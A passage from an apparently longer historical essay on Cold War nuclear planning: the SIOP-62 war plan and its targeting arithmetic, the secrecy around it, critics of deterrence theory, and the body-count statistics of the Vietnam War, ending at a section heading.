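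The Board thought the fear was real among at least some Soviet leaders, but called its account a plausible interpretation of incomplete evidence. The National Security Archive (2015), which had fought for twelve years to obtain the review, says more firmly that the war scare was real. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* reports that historians still disagree about the danger. Some rank November 1983 second only to the Cuban missile crisis, while others find it much less dramatic.

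The Board's main complaint holds whoever is right. It wanted analysts to set out each major explanation of Soviet behaviour and weight it both by how likely it was and by the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 analysts could reasonably have judged propaganda the most likely explanation. But if they mistook real fear for propaganda, the United States might hold another provocative exercise and set off the Soviet warning system, whereas the opposite mistake would probably not lead it to do anything that made war more likely. Analysts would not have found this danger by imagining a stronger and more aggressive Soviet Union, because it came from Soviet leaders who thought their country was becoming weaker.

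## Secrecy and the nuclear war plan

From 1960 the United States had one plan for general nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The Soviet officers who feared an American first strike had never seen it. Reading it would not have reassured them, because it consistently included an option to strike first if the Soviet Union seemed about to attack, as Burr (2007) notes in *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*. Hardly any Americans had seen the plan either. Several outsiders who saw the first version, SIOP-62 (named for the 1962 fiscal year), were appalled by how much it would destroy.

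### Who would write the plan

Until 1960 each major commander drew up his own nuclear plans, and several often planned to strike the same target. Thomas Gates, Eisenhower's last Secretary of Defense, wanted one target list and one plan. He proposed that General Thomas Power, who commanded Strategic Air Command (SAC), do the work with a staff from all the services at SAC's headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska.

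Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, took his objections to Eisenhower. In his *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, published by the Office of the Historian, Burke recalled telling the President that SAC would produce a completely different target list from one made by the Joint Chiefs' own staff, and that if the Chiefs' organisation could not write the plan, it would have great difficulty checking it. Eisenhower thought it mattered little who wrote the plan, because the Chiefs could check it. Burke had an interest in the outcome, since the Navy's new Polaris missile submarines were competing with the Air Force's bombers, but he was right that the plan would be hard to check. By November, according to *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, a memo by the Navy officer Blackburn (1960), the Air Force held 146 of the 200 posts in Omaha and headed every division.

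### From 80,000 places to 1,060 aim points

The Joint Chiefs of Staff described the method in *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962*, their 1961 briefing for President Kennedy. The staff began with the Bombing Encyclopedia, a list of more than 80,000 possible targets, and cut it to 3,729 installations. Many of these stood close enough together for one weapon to destroy several, so 1,060 aim points covered them all.

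The planners also gave each target points for its importance. SAC had one scale for military targets and another for cities and industry. Burke explained in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* (1960) that the two scales were mathematically incompatible, so the staff blended them into a third by "an arbitrary judgment". The whole list was worth about 5,000,000 points, a figure that implied far more precision than this method could support.

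The draft policy that Gates enclosed in his *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* (1960) required a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and major headquarters, and the same probability of severe damage to half the industrial floor space in major urban areas. The necessary weapons also had to have at least a 75 per cent chance of reaching each target. The planners assigned weapons to each aim point until they reached the assurance they wanted, then worked out routes and timings so that no explosion would destroy another American bomber. The full plan used 3,267 weapons, about three for each aim point.

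### How caution added up

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in the White House, reviewed the plan in September 1961. According to the figures in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen 1961), an average weapon had a 56.8 per cent chance of getting through and exploding on its target. If weapons fail independently, sending several gives the following results.

| Weapons sent | Chance that at least one arrives (per cent) | Average number that arrive |
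|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 81 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 92 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 97 | 2.3 |

Two weapons per aim point satisfy the 75 per cent minimum. The planners averaged 85 per cent, and Blackburn reported that they sought as much as 97 per cent for about 200 aim points. Reaching 97 per cent takes four weapons each, and the fourth adds less than five percentage points.

The rules for damage also inflated the size of the weapons. Blackburn complained that the staff calculated it would take 300 to 500 kilotons to do what 20 kilotons had done to Hiroshima. According to the National Security Archive, the planners' rules would have called for three 80-kiloton weapons against Nagasaki, which a 22-kiloton bomb had devastated. George Rathjens, a White House scientist, looked through an atlas in Omaha for a Soviet city resembling Hiroshima and asked what the planners had assigned to it. He recalled in *War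 and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, that they had assigned one weapon of about four megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and three more of over a megaton each.

Rathjens was speaking from memory 26 years later, and his city may have had military targets nearby. But even the Nagasaki figure is more than ten times the explosive power that did the damage in 1945. One reason is that the planners did not count damage from fire. The Army and Navy argued that counting fire and radiation would allow the planners to use fewer or smaller weapons.

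The planners had a sensible reason for sending several weapons to one target. They had no figure for how many bombers a Soviet surprise attack would destroy on the ground, so they aimed weapons from different bases at the same target in case some were lost. But they used essentially the same plan for striking first, when few bombers would have been lost this way and most of the spare weapons would have been launched too.

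Kaysen reported that the full force was expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population, and that the part kept on alert would kill 37 per cent. Those figures covered only deaths in the first 72 hours. The toll from the alert force alone was about one and a half times McNamara's later standard of 25 per cent.

### What the reviewers told two presidents

George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Omaha in November 1960 with Rathjens and Herbert Scoville of the CIA. The staff there stressed that their procedure was objective and made heavy use of computers. In his *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, he reported that so many steps involved judgment that the points and the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". The staff had worked out two important parts of the plan by machine and then redone them by hand. He also saw how the method could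 justify buying more weapons. If planners later applied it inefficiently to the smaller force that might survive a Soviet attack, they would obtain "evidence" that the United States had too few weapons.

He still advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect, as the best anyone could expect in the time available, and to revise the rules for the next one. Rathjens remembered the President as visibly upset by the scale of destruction. Rathjens was astonished that Eisenhower neither changed the plan nor replaced Power.

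Gates and the military chiefs approved SIOP-62 in Omaha at the start of December. Burke wrote afterwards that they had done so on the basis of Power's presentation, "without study of SIOP by conferees", and that the target list was not yet available. Kent, then an Air Force colonel, writes in his memoir that he had made approval easier by proposing to define the plan as only a list of which weapon went to which aim point. Power invited the Army and Navy to suggest changes to that list and accepted every one, so Power could tell Gates that nobody disputed the plan. The definition left out how many bombers would get through, how hard the targets were and how much destruction was enough, so Gates did not have to settle those questions.

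The Joint Chiefs briefed Kennedy on the plan in September 1961. It had 14 options, but they differed in how long the forces had to prepare, and the Chiefs told him the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". He could order the forces to spare Eastern Europe, apart from its air defences, or even to spare cities, but only by accepting "grave risks". The Chiefs also doubted that sparing cities would achieve much, because about 800 of the roughly 1,000 aim points were military, many of them were near cities, and fallout would kill millions anyway. The declassified text contains no estimate of total deaths, though censors removed the charts.

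Kaysen had written his critique a week earlier. He had little confidence in the damage calculations, because their inputs were highly uncertain and the planners showed one set of results instead of a range. His own alternative was also uncertain. He sketched a surprise first strike in which 41 bombers would reach Soviet airfields and missile sites undetected, killing perhaps 500,000 to a million people. He allowed for losing a quarter of the aircraft on the way, a figure he called "quite arbitrary", and admitted that some Soviet weapons might escape destruction.

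Ellsberg, who was also advising the Pentagon that year, describes in *The Doomsday Machine* a sheet of paper with the Joint Chiefs' estimate of deaths from an American first strike, not counting any from Soviet retaliation. The strike would kill 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China at once and another 50 million within six months. About 100 million more would die in Eastern Europe and, depending on the wind, perhaps another 100 million in neighbouring countries such as Finland and Japan.

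Other official figures from 1961 are lower. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives estimates of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. Kaysen's tables show about 4 million casualties in Eastern Europe, compared with Ellsberg's 100 million. Kaysen counted only the forces committed to the SIOP, which might explain some of this 25-fold gap but hardly all of it. A reply about casualties from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs was still classified in 2011. Every version of the total exceeds 200 million dead, but Ellsberg's figure of over 500 million depends on his own account.

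### Instructions that did not reach the targeting tables

Gates's policy had called for a "minimum list of targets". Blackburn complained that no such list had emerged, and that the staff had found targets for every weapon the commanders supplied. In May 1961, McNamara's office asked for larger changes, in a memorandum that Ellsberg drafted. The office wanted the President to be able to spare cities, leave whole countries out of the war and hold forces in reserve.

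The next plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis. It divided its attacks into those on nuclear forces, those on other military targets outside cities, and those on targets in cities. The President could order the first alone, the first two, or all three. He could also withhold attacks on China, which Ellsberg had found was almost impossible under the earlier plans.

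Much of the plan stayed the same despite these options. According to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), the Joint Chiefs still required a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to bomber and missile bases. If two options needed the same weapons, the staff was to favour the one that attacked everything. Power saw no need to overhaul the methods, and the Navy's Atlantic and Pacific representatives protested that the methods had hardly changed. Fallout on some friendly and neutral countries would still exceed the Chiefs' limits under certain conditions. The Chiefs approved the plan anyway and asked the staff to keep trying to meet the limits.

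This resistance was partly practical. Commanders doubted their communications would survive long enough for anyone to control a selective war, and they had too few missiles to keep a protected reserve.

Outside scrutiny became harder in August 1961, when Power learned that civilian organisations had taken part in a Navy war game of SIOP-62. He said they might have found out about weaknesses, tactics and ways of penetrating Soviet defences. He stopped his own staff's manual games and had the information destroyed, and the Joint Chiefs then barred civilian contractors from gaming current plans.

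A few years later three Pentagon analysts criticised about ten of Omaha's planning factors, and McNamara was ready to appoint a group to review them. The Air Force chief of staff asked Kent to discredit the critique. Kent picked the criticism that the analysts had worded most rashly. Intelligence suggested that the Soviets were building about 40 anti-missile sites around Tallinn, in Estonia, with interceptors that might succeed 20 to 80 per cent of the time. Planners in Omaha had aimed five warheads at each site, 200 in all, and the analysts called this "ridiculous".

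Kent considered an attack with 1,000 warheads and assumed that each site had 15 interceptors that worked 80 per cent of the time. If the Americans ignored the sites, 520 warheads would reach their targets. If they aimed 200 at the sites, 694 of the other 800 would get through, so Omaha's number was about right. But if the interceptors worked only 20 per cent of the time, the same method gives 880 warheads getting through when the Americans ignore the sites and 800 when they aim 200 at them. The allocation made sense only if the interceptors' reliability was near the high, pessimistic end of the range. The analysts refused to play what they called "a numbers game", and the proposed review of all the planning factors came to nothing.

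### The reviews that cut the list

According to Burr, presidents did not get limited nuclear options until the late 1970s and early 1980s. A thorough civilian review of the targets took longer still. Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, led a small team that compared the target list with what presidents had ordered. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* that the team finished in 1991 with little help from other agencies or the White House, and that planners had already removed the East European targets.

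General Lee Butler, who took command of SAC that year, went through the plan himself, target by target, asking why each needed to be struck and with how many weapons. The blog post *Nuclear Targeting Strategy* (2017) reports that he removed about 75 per cent of the targets. It quotes him calling the SIOP the "most absurd and irresponsible document" he had ever reviewed, except perhaps its Soviet counterpart.

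Many targets were cut because the Warsaw Pact was dissolving and the Soviet Union broke up at the end of 1991, so the size of these cuts does not measure how much of the earlier targeting was mistaken. The National Security Archive adds that classification hides whether Butler's changes lasted. Butler's reaction is more telling, because he had worked on targeting and damage rules for the Joint Chiefs and so had long held the necessary clearances, yet the plan's contents still shocked him when he read them page by page.

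### Did secrecy cause the errors?

Eisenhower, Gates, Burke and Kistiakowsky all had access to SIOP-62, and several of them objected to it. Kennedy and McNamara knew the main facts within months of taking office. Secrecy therefore cannot explain why the plan went into effect. Deadlines, rivalry between the services and the convenience of Kent's definition did more to get it approved. Openness did not guarantee good reasoning either, since McNamara's published standard for assured destruction was not based on any evidence about Soviet leaders.

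Secrecy made the errors harder to correct. It limited the number of critics, and most of them worked for a service with a stake in the answer or depended on the planners in Omaha for their data. Kistiakowsky had only a few days of briefings. When one group of critics lost an argument, as the Pentagon analysts did over Tallinn, nobody outside could take it up. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Butler calls the secrecy around nuclear planning "virtually impenetrable".

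Some of the secrecy was necessary. An enemy who knew the bombers' routes, the timing of the strikes or the faults of a particular missile could have used that knowledge to defeat the attack. Power's complaint about the Navy's war game concerned information of this kind. But independent analysts could have examined the reasoning behind the plan using invented cities and weapons, without learning where any bomber would fly. They could have studied why a target needed a 97 per cent assurance when the policy asked for 75, why the planners left out fire, and how they had blended two scales of points.

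The two are not always easy to separate. An enemy could estimate how reliable the weapons were from a published assurance level and the number of weapons per target. Kaysen also found officials who feared that greater flexibility, if widely known, would tempt the Soviets to attack.

McNamara's strategy, however, depended on the Soviets knowing part of the reasoning. He hoped that if the United States spared Soviet cities, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones, and he explained the idea to NATO ministers in May 1962. The Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy in September 1961 that the Soviets might well be unable to tell an attack on military targets from an all-out one. This objection was serious, but the briefing that contained it stayed secret until 1986, when the government released part of it.

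## What critics of deterrence theory said at the time

Anyone could read the strategists' books and essays, though few outsiders could read the war plan. Wohlstetter's essay on the balance of terror reached a wide public in the journal *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* and Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* came out the next year. By 1966 critics had attacked most of the premises behind this literature. Some were scientists who had advised commanders in the Second World War and thought the new strategists were misusing their methods. Others objected to the politics or the morality of the work.

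### A science without data

Patrick Blackett, whose group had found the mistake in the depth-charge settings, criticised the strategists in the magazine *Encounter* in April 1961. Wohlstetter had named him among the eminent people who believed that two nuclear powers would deter each other almost automatically. Wartime analysts had built their theories on data from recent operations, as American Heritage describes, and Blackett's main complaint was that nuclear strategists had no such data. He warned that the answers from an abstract model of war depended on its assumptions.

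Blackett's own work shows that records of an earlier war could mislead too. In the late 1940s he used the American survey of wartime bombing to argue that decisive results against the Soviet Union would take thousands of atomic bombs. William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter, thought fifty would be enough. Torrey (1949), in *Letters on Blackett's book*, called the range "astonishing" and complained that reviewers had passed quickly over Blackett's use of the survey data. Blackett had better evidence than most people who wrote about the bomb, but he still had to assume that atomic bombing would resemble the bombing the survey had measured.

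Blackett's opponents also noticed that he relied on a theory of deterrence himself. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) cited his essay just after saying that the deterrents on both sides "really deter", a claim nobody had data for either. Wohlstetter later complained that Blackett had gone from doubting that atomic bombs could defeat a determined people to relying on American threats against Soviet cities.

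Wohlstetter defended his work most fully much later, in an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books in November 1985. He wrote that game theory had played no part in the air-base study, and that Blackett could not have known what was in it because it was top secret in 1961. The team included an aeronautical engineer, a civil engineer who had built overseas bases and a former combat bombardier. It gave 92 briefings in 1953. Strategic Air Command adopted the main recommendation that October and practised the new method in exercises in 1954 and 1955. Wohlstetter argued that an unsound study could not have survived scrutiny by officers whose lives depended on it.

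This is a good reply on the bombers. The exercises could test whether crews were able to land at a distant base, refuel and leave within a few hours, which is the kind of check Blackett wanted, but not how the Soviet Union would attack. Scrutiny by Air Force officers is weaker evidence than Wohlstetter supposed, because senior officers also approved the first SIOP.

Blackett also accused the theorists of holding that the West must plan against what the Soviet Union could do, while the Soviet Union should plan according to what the West intended. He thought it "absurd" to expect an enemy to base its military policy on the West's opinion of its own moral character. Some strategists avoided this mistake. Oskar Morgenstern, for example, argued that the United States was safer if the Soviet Union also had a retaliatory force that could survive an attack. But Reagan's national security adviser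 was still making the mistake in the 1980s.

### Whose judgment?

By 1962 Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had advised Allied commanders on bombing, was chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence. In *Judgment and control in modern warfare*, published that year in *Foreign Affairs*, he doubted that commanders could control a nuclear battle, and he did not believe that calculation could replace their judgment. In July 1985 he reviewed a history of the nuclear strategists and, by Wohlstetter's account, called them "instant experts" who knew nothing of logistics or the limits of weapons.

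Wohlstetter wrote back that his team's qualifications had compared well with the ones Zuckerman brought to the war, which were medical training and a study of the sex life of apes. Zuckerman agreed that these would have been poor preparation, but answered that the wartime commanders he worked for had not wanted his opinion until he knew enough about actual operations. He could not see how years in industrial quality control had prepared Wohlstetter to plan strategy.

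Wohlstetter had a fair point, despite the insult. Nobody had experience of fighting a nuclear war, so a general who relied on memories of bombing Germany was extrapolating, just as an economist was. The officers who wrote the first SIOP had plenty of military experience, but their plan still appalled several of the people who reviewed it.

Zuckerman also thought that the Air Force could have learned little from the air-base study, since everyone regarded airfields as vulnerable. But a planner would still have needed detailed work on distances and warning times to find out which way of basing the bombers was safest. Richard Betts made a broader case for civilian analysts in *Should Strategic Studies Survive* (1997). He argued that decisions about force will be uninformed, and therefore irresponsible, without expertise that combines political, economic and military judgment.

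Zuckerman's objection is more convincing when the calculation concerns something a commander or politician would have to judge anyway, such as whether a frightened government will back down. Neither the analyst nor the general has much evidence about that, and expressing the answer as a number can hide how little they know.

### Probabilities, values and conscience

Anatol Rapoport, himself a game theorist, was better placed than most critics to attack the mathematics. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he argued that the strategists' calculations required numbers that did not exist. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many houses, but a particular nuclear war would be a unique event, with no record of similar wars from which to estimate its probability. The harm of losing a country was no easier to measure. People now make the same complaint about estimates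 of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.

An invented example shows how much can depend on such numbers. Suppose that under one policy the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year and a war would kill 100 million people. Under another policy, which spares cities, the chance is 2 per cent and a war would kill 40 million. The first policy then averages 1 million deaths a year and the second 800,000, so the second looks better. But if the chance of war under the first policy is really 0.7 per cent, the first is better. Forty years of experience would hardly settle which figure is right, because the chance of avoiding war for that long is about two in three at 1 per cent a year and about three in four at 0.7 per cent.

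The strategists' best answer is that a government that refuses to calculate has to make the same assumptions without stating them. In the example, a president who wants to keep expected deaths low should prefer the first policy only if he thinks the second makes war more than two and a half times as likely. He can't learn from the arithmetic whether it does, but he can learn what he would have to believe, and his advisers can then argue about that. If he chooses by instinct, his choice still depends on that belief, but he may never notice.

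Rapoport had a further objection that this answer does not address. Comparing the two policies by expected deaths assumes that the choice is about expected deaths. Both policies involve threatening to kill millions of people, and the comparison leaves out whether a government may make such a threat at all. Rapoport thought strategic reasoning and conscience were different ways of thinking, and that people trained in strategic reasoning would stop asking questions of conscience.

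Schelling, who reviewed the book for the *American Economic Review*, did not quite fit the type of thinker it described, since he doubted how much game theory had done for strategy. Kahn conceded even more in a letter headed *On Thermonuclear War*. He was answering a critic, William Lee Miller, who had called Kahn's book amoral and had written that the subject was too important to leave to game theorists. Kahn replied that Miller was "emphatically right" about the game theorists, that game theory could contribute very little, and that he was very sympathetic to Miller's main argument.

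Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, gave the most considered reply to the critics' moral objections. He had run the British Foreign Office's arms control research unit under Harold Wilson's government, according to *Remembering Hedley* (Bell and Thatcher, 2008), so he knew the strategists' work as a colleague. In *Strategic Studies and Its Critics* (1968), Bull dismissed some attacks as too scurrilous to answer but thought others raised "issues of real importance". He found strategists neither more nor less sensitive to moral questions than other educated people in the West. John Garnett's *Strategic Studies and Its Assumptions*, a textbook chapter from the 1970s, quotes Bull with approval and adds that nobody accuses doctors who study cancer of being in favour of it.

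The comparison with doctors fits a historian who studies why wars start. It fits less well for an adviser who recommends which targets to threaten, because cancer specialists don't advise people on how to cause cancer. Garnett himself accepts that deterrence includes the moral position that killing innocent people is sometimes justifiable. He thinks moral questions require different expertise from the strategist's, and would leave them to philosophers and theologians. This division of labour is reasonable if someone in the government consults the philosophers before it chooses a policy.

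Bernard Brodie, who had helped RAND calculate the effects of the hydrogen bomb, still had little patience with the critics in 1964. In a letter in Worldview's *Morals and Strategy*, one writer protested that Brodie had used him or her to represent intellectuals who disdained mathematical planning while enjoying the security it provided. By 1973, however, Brodie was writing in *War and Politics* that the morality of acts of war was "not a popular subject" among soldiers, their civilian associates or writers on strategy. In the same passage, quoted by Anthony Burke, he wrote that soldiers tended to call the matter irrelevant or to fall back on "some convenient sophistry".

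Brodie had also changed his mind about method. His 1949 article "Strategy as a Science" had recommended economics as a model. By 1971, when he published the retrospective "Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?", he thought that too many analysts had come to strategy with training in economics or mathematics but little political sense and little knowledge of diplomatic and military history. This was partly a quarrel with former colleagues, and Brodie was a political scientist defending his own subject. But he had watched systems analysis develop at RAND from the beginning, so no one could dismiss him, as Wohlstetter dismissed Blackett, for not having seen the work.

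### Politics presented as expertise

The American political theorist Philip Green made the most detailed attack in his book *Deadly Logic* (1966), after setting out much of the case in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence* (1964). He objected to strategists presenting political views about the Cold War as scientific findings, though not to anyone holding such views. Presenting them this way would lead a casual reader to conclude that anyone who opposed nuclear deterrence must be biased or ignorant.

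Green's main example was Kahn, who had led a RAND study of civil defence in 1958 and drew on it for his book. Green pointed out that nobody had ever observed civil defence in a nuclear war. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and Green could find no principle behind his choice of figure. Readers could not reproduce Kahn's results without knowing why he chose one figure rather than another. The wide range was not a fault in itself, since attacks differ in size and Kahn was at least showing that the answer varied.

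Kahn himself supplied the most damaging evidence. He was confident that a country like the United States could cope with radioactivity, physical destruction or heavy casualties if each occurred alone. In a real war they would all occur together, but Kahn acknowledged that his study had not looked at how these effects interacted, and that if they all happened at once "one cannot help but have some doubts".

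Green treated Schelling with more respect but thought he had generalized too quickly from laboratory experiments to world politics. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people who could not communicate each divided $100 into two piles. If they chose the same division, they kept the money; otherwise they got nothing. Most chose fifty-fifty. Schelling inferred that opponents could find an obvious stopping point without talking, and that in a limited war the line between using and not using nuclear weapons might be such a point. Green replied that Schelling's volunteers came from the same culture and had no real quarrel. The psychologist Morton Deutsch ran similar experiments but made his subjects hostile to one another, and he reached roughly the opposite conclusion.

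Green was right that the experiment could not support so large a claim. Later evidence gives the claim more support, though it does not show that Schelling's explanation is correct. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The Soviet officers interviewed after the Cold War doubted that a nuclear war could stay limited for long, which suggests that they also saw the first use of nuclear weapons as the threshold that mattered.

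Green thought the theory's most demanding assumption was rationality. For deterrence to work as the theorists described, most decision-makers in every nuclear power had to act rationally most of the time, and for the sake of deterrence rather than some other goal. He thought even the American government by itself looked more like a battlefield between rival ideas of the national interest. Bull defended the strategists but made fun of the same assumption. He wrote that the "strategic man" of their theories turned out on closer acquaintance to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety".

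Wohlstetter's article "Scientists, Seers and Strategy" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1963) turned the charge of false expertise back on the critics. Physicists who had helped to build the bomb were speaking as authorities on how governments should behave now that they had it. He complained that, as far as he knew, none of the scientists at the first Pugwash conferences, where researchers from East and West discussed disarmament, had done "any empirical study of military operations likely in a nuclear war". He had a point, because a physicist can know how a warhead works without knowing how an air force will use it. Green answered that using a computer did not make a study like Kahn's more empirical than the opinions of Bertrand Russell, the philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons.

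Green believed that the theories were elaborate ways of describing policies the strategists already supported. People with the same training and methods reached incompatible conclusions, which is some evidence for his view. Kahn wanted the United States to be able to strike first, while Morgenstern wanted the Soviet force to be safe from such a strike, and the technique cannot have produced both recommendations. But the disagreement also counts against the idea that the strategists were simply speaking for the government. Green's complaint about what they left out was stronger. Kahn had only contempt for disarmament and never analysed it, although he analysed fallout shelters at length.

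A recent history casts doubt on the independence of the more moderate strategists too. *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) questions the standard story that independent scientists discovered "strategic stability" by following the logic of strategy. Many of these scientists were government consultants, and many of the arrangements the historian uncovered were not public.

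### Did the theories matter?

Zuckerman thought the critics and the strategists were both exaggerating the strategists' influence. He wrote in 1985 that in all his years of work on British and NATO nuclear policy, he had never heard a political or military authority refer to Wohlstetter or to game theory. He believed the strategists had influenced public opinion and little else. Thomas Powers, an American writer on nuclear weapons, agreed in the same exchange that the strategists had not controlled the war plans. He thought their real influence was on Secretaries of Defense, who badly needed a way to reassure the public about owning weapons that nobody could safely use.

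The historian Bruce Kuklick took a similar view in *Blind Oracles* (2006), a study of intellectuals and American foreign policy. He argued that politicians mostly made their decisions for other reasons, and that experts then supplied justifications. Marc Trachtenberg gave the strategists more credit in *History and Strategy* (1991). He took their arguments seriously as an attempt to solve a new problem, and regarded Wohlstetter's 1959 article as probably the most important in the history of American strategic thought. But he thought the field had largely run out of new ideas by about 1966.

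S. M. Amadae (2018) makes the strongest claim for game theory's influence, arguing in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* that it had a "defining impact" on Cold War strategy and that by the 1970s it was hard to take part in debates about nuclear weapons without it. Amadae also argues that game theory favoured preparing to fight and win a nuclear war over holding weapons only to retaliate. Barry O'Neill, however, found hardly any strategic conclusions that anyone had derived from a game. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as influence. A theory can shape how people talk about nuclear weapons, and which arguments they find respectable, without anyone solving a game. Such influence would support Amadae's point about the debates, but not the claim that game theory led planners to prepare to fight and win.

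Each historian's account explains some decisions better than others. Kuklick is persuasive about assured destruction, because McNamara's threshold moved while his target for the number of missiles depended heavily on what Congress and the Air Force would accept. He is less persuasive about the air-base study, because Strategic Air Command changed how it planned to operate within months of hearing the results, even if Wohlstetter exaggerated when he claimed that the study saved some $9 billion. Glenn Kent's work on missile defence also gave McNamara a reason to refuse weapons that the Army wanted. The SIOP supports Zuckerman and Powers, since officers in Omaha wrote it with their own methods and resisted civilian attempts to change it. The analysts therefore had the most influence when they compared ways of doing something a military customer already wanted to do, or gave a Secretary of Defense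 grounds to refuse a request.

### Objections to models and objections to their use

Blackett's warning that assumptions determine answers applies to a general's intuition as much as to any model, so it is no reason to prefer the general. The Spectator (1968) made a related point in a review of Andrew Wilson's book on war gaming. Wilson blamed the games for bad decisions, but the reviewer found no serious evidence that commanders had built the results into policy uncritically. In Germany before 1914, by Wilson's own account, mistakes coincided with the suppression of inconvenient results. The reviewer concluded that the fault lay in how governments made policy.

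Much of Green's criticism is also about how the analysis is used. An analyst can publish the reasons for each figure, say which judgments are political and add disarmament to the list of alternatives, though that doesn't guarantee disarmament will be considered fairly. The political scientist J. David Singer tried to argue for it in the deterrence theorists' own terms, and Green thought he ended up making a better case against reasonable proposals than for them. Rapoport's moral objection is harder to answer. A government can instruct its analysts to rule out any plan that deliberately kills civilians and compare the rest, but that instruction has to come from outside the model.

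The lack of data matters more for some questions than for others. In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, a 1968 RAND paper, Wohlstetter explained how to compare alternatives without accurate estimates. The analyst resolves each uncertainty in favour of the option that seems worse. If that option still loses, accurate figures would not change the result. For example, in the air-base study's case of a moderate Soviet attack, the force that fought from overseas bases would have cost more than the one that refuelled on the ground even if its true cost had been 40 per cent below the estimate.

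This method works only if the analyst knows which direction of error is safer. Nobody knew whether it was safer to overestimate or underestimate the destruction needed to deter Soviet leaders. An analyst who assumed, out of caution, that they were very hard to deter would recommend a larger and more accurate force, which Soviet officers could then have seen as preparation for a first strike.

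## Measuring the Vietnam War

Blackett complained that the nuclear strategists had no data from recent operations, but in Vietnam the Pentagon had plenty. Soldiers counted bodies, airmen counted flights and bombs, and advisers filled in questionnaires about thousands of hamlets. The data were still misleading. Some figures measured the wrong thing, and others became unreliable once officers' careers depended on them. Even when analysts in Washington reached a sound conclusion, the commanders running the war didn't have to act on it.

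### A budget organised by mission

Before McNamara, each armed service drew up its own budget. The Air Force weighed its bombers against its fighters, but hardly anyone compared the bombers with the Navy's missile submarines, although both existed to retaliate against the Soviet Union. McNamara introduced the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS), which grouped spending by mission. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, likens it to a system he had used at the Ford Motor Company. Analysts compared the programmes that could perform each mission, and the most cost-effective ones went into a five-year spending plan. McNamara set out the force levels he wanted in draft memoranda to the President, some of which contained the assured destruction standard.

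According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, two of the ideas behind the system were that officials should decide by explicit criteria of national interest rather than by compromise between institutions, and that they should consider needs and costs together. Through the reforms, McNamara and his deputy also centralised authority in an unprecedented way, according to *Civilian Control*. Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968) dates his promotion to Assistant Secretary of Defense for Systems Analysis to July 1965. President Johnson sent about 200,000 troops to South Vietnam that year.

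PPBS was suited to deciding what to buy. A bomber and a submarine missile can do the same physical job, such as delivering 400 warheads after a surprise attack, and an analyst can estimate what each costs. In Vietnam, the United States wanted a stable non-communist state in the south that could survive without massive American help. That depended partly on whether villagers would pay taxes to their government, join its organisations and tell it where the insurgents were.

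Operations researchers in the Second World War had also measured a campaign in progress, but each submarine sunk contributed directly to winning the Battle of the Atlantic. In Vietnam, there was no known way to translate a count of destroyed bunkers into progress towards a legitimate government. *The War in Numbers*, a chapter in the Cambridge history of the war, suggests that heavy reliance on statistics was perhaps inevitable, because progress against guerrillas could not often be measured by the capture of cities. McNamara, who had done statistical work for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War, may have increased that reliance.

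### The body count and the crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) lists the Army's preferred measures as the count of enemy dead, the days large units spent on operations, the ammunition they used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The "crossover point" was the moment when the enemy's deaths and defections would exceed its new recruits. After that, the enemy force would shrink until it could no longer fight.

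The calculation subtracts enemy replacements from enemy losses, and small errors in either figure can reverse the result. Suppose that commanders report 3,000 enemy losses a week and the enemy replaces 2,700. The enemy force appears to be shrinking by 300 men a week. But if the reports are 20 per cent too high, real losses are 2,500 and the force is growing by 200. The replacement figure was no more reliable, because American intelligence agencies disagreed about how many troops the enemy had. Westmoreland nonetheless told Johnson in April 1967 that the crossover seemed to have come in March, except in the two northernmost provinces.

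Even with honest counting, the body count would have been a bad proxy for enemy strength, mainly because the enemy's losses also depended on its choices. A guerrilla force that is losing too many men can avoid battle until recruits replace them, so heavy losses in one month are a poor guide to the next. A quiet month is just as hard to interpret. A HistoryNet review of a book by the historian Gregory Daddis asks how the Americans could tell an enemy too weak to fight from one waiting for a better moment.

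A historian writing for the History News Network disputes the claim, made in many histories, that the body count was the Army's only measure of progress. An article in War on the Rocks reports that Westmoreland's headquarters collected more than 180 measures and that he was cautious about the body count's accuracy, but adds that none of these measures captured the complexity of the war. A commander with that many indicators still has to decide which to believe when they conflict.

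### When careers depended on the count

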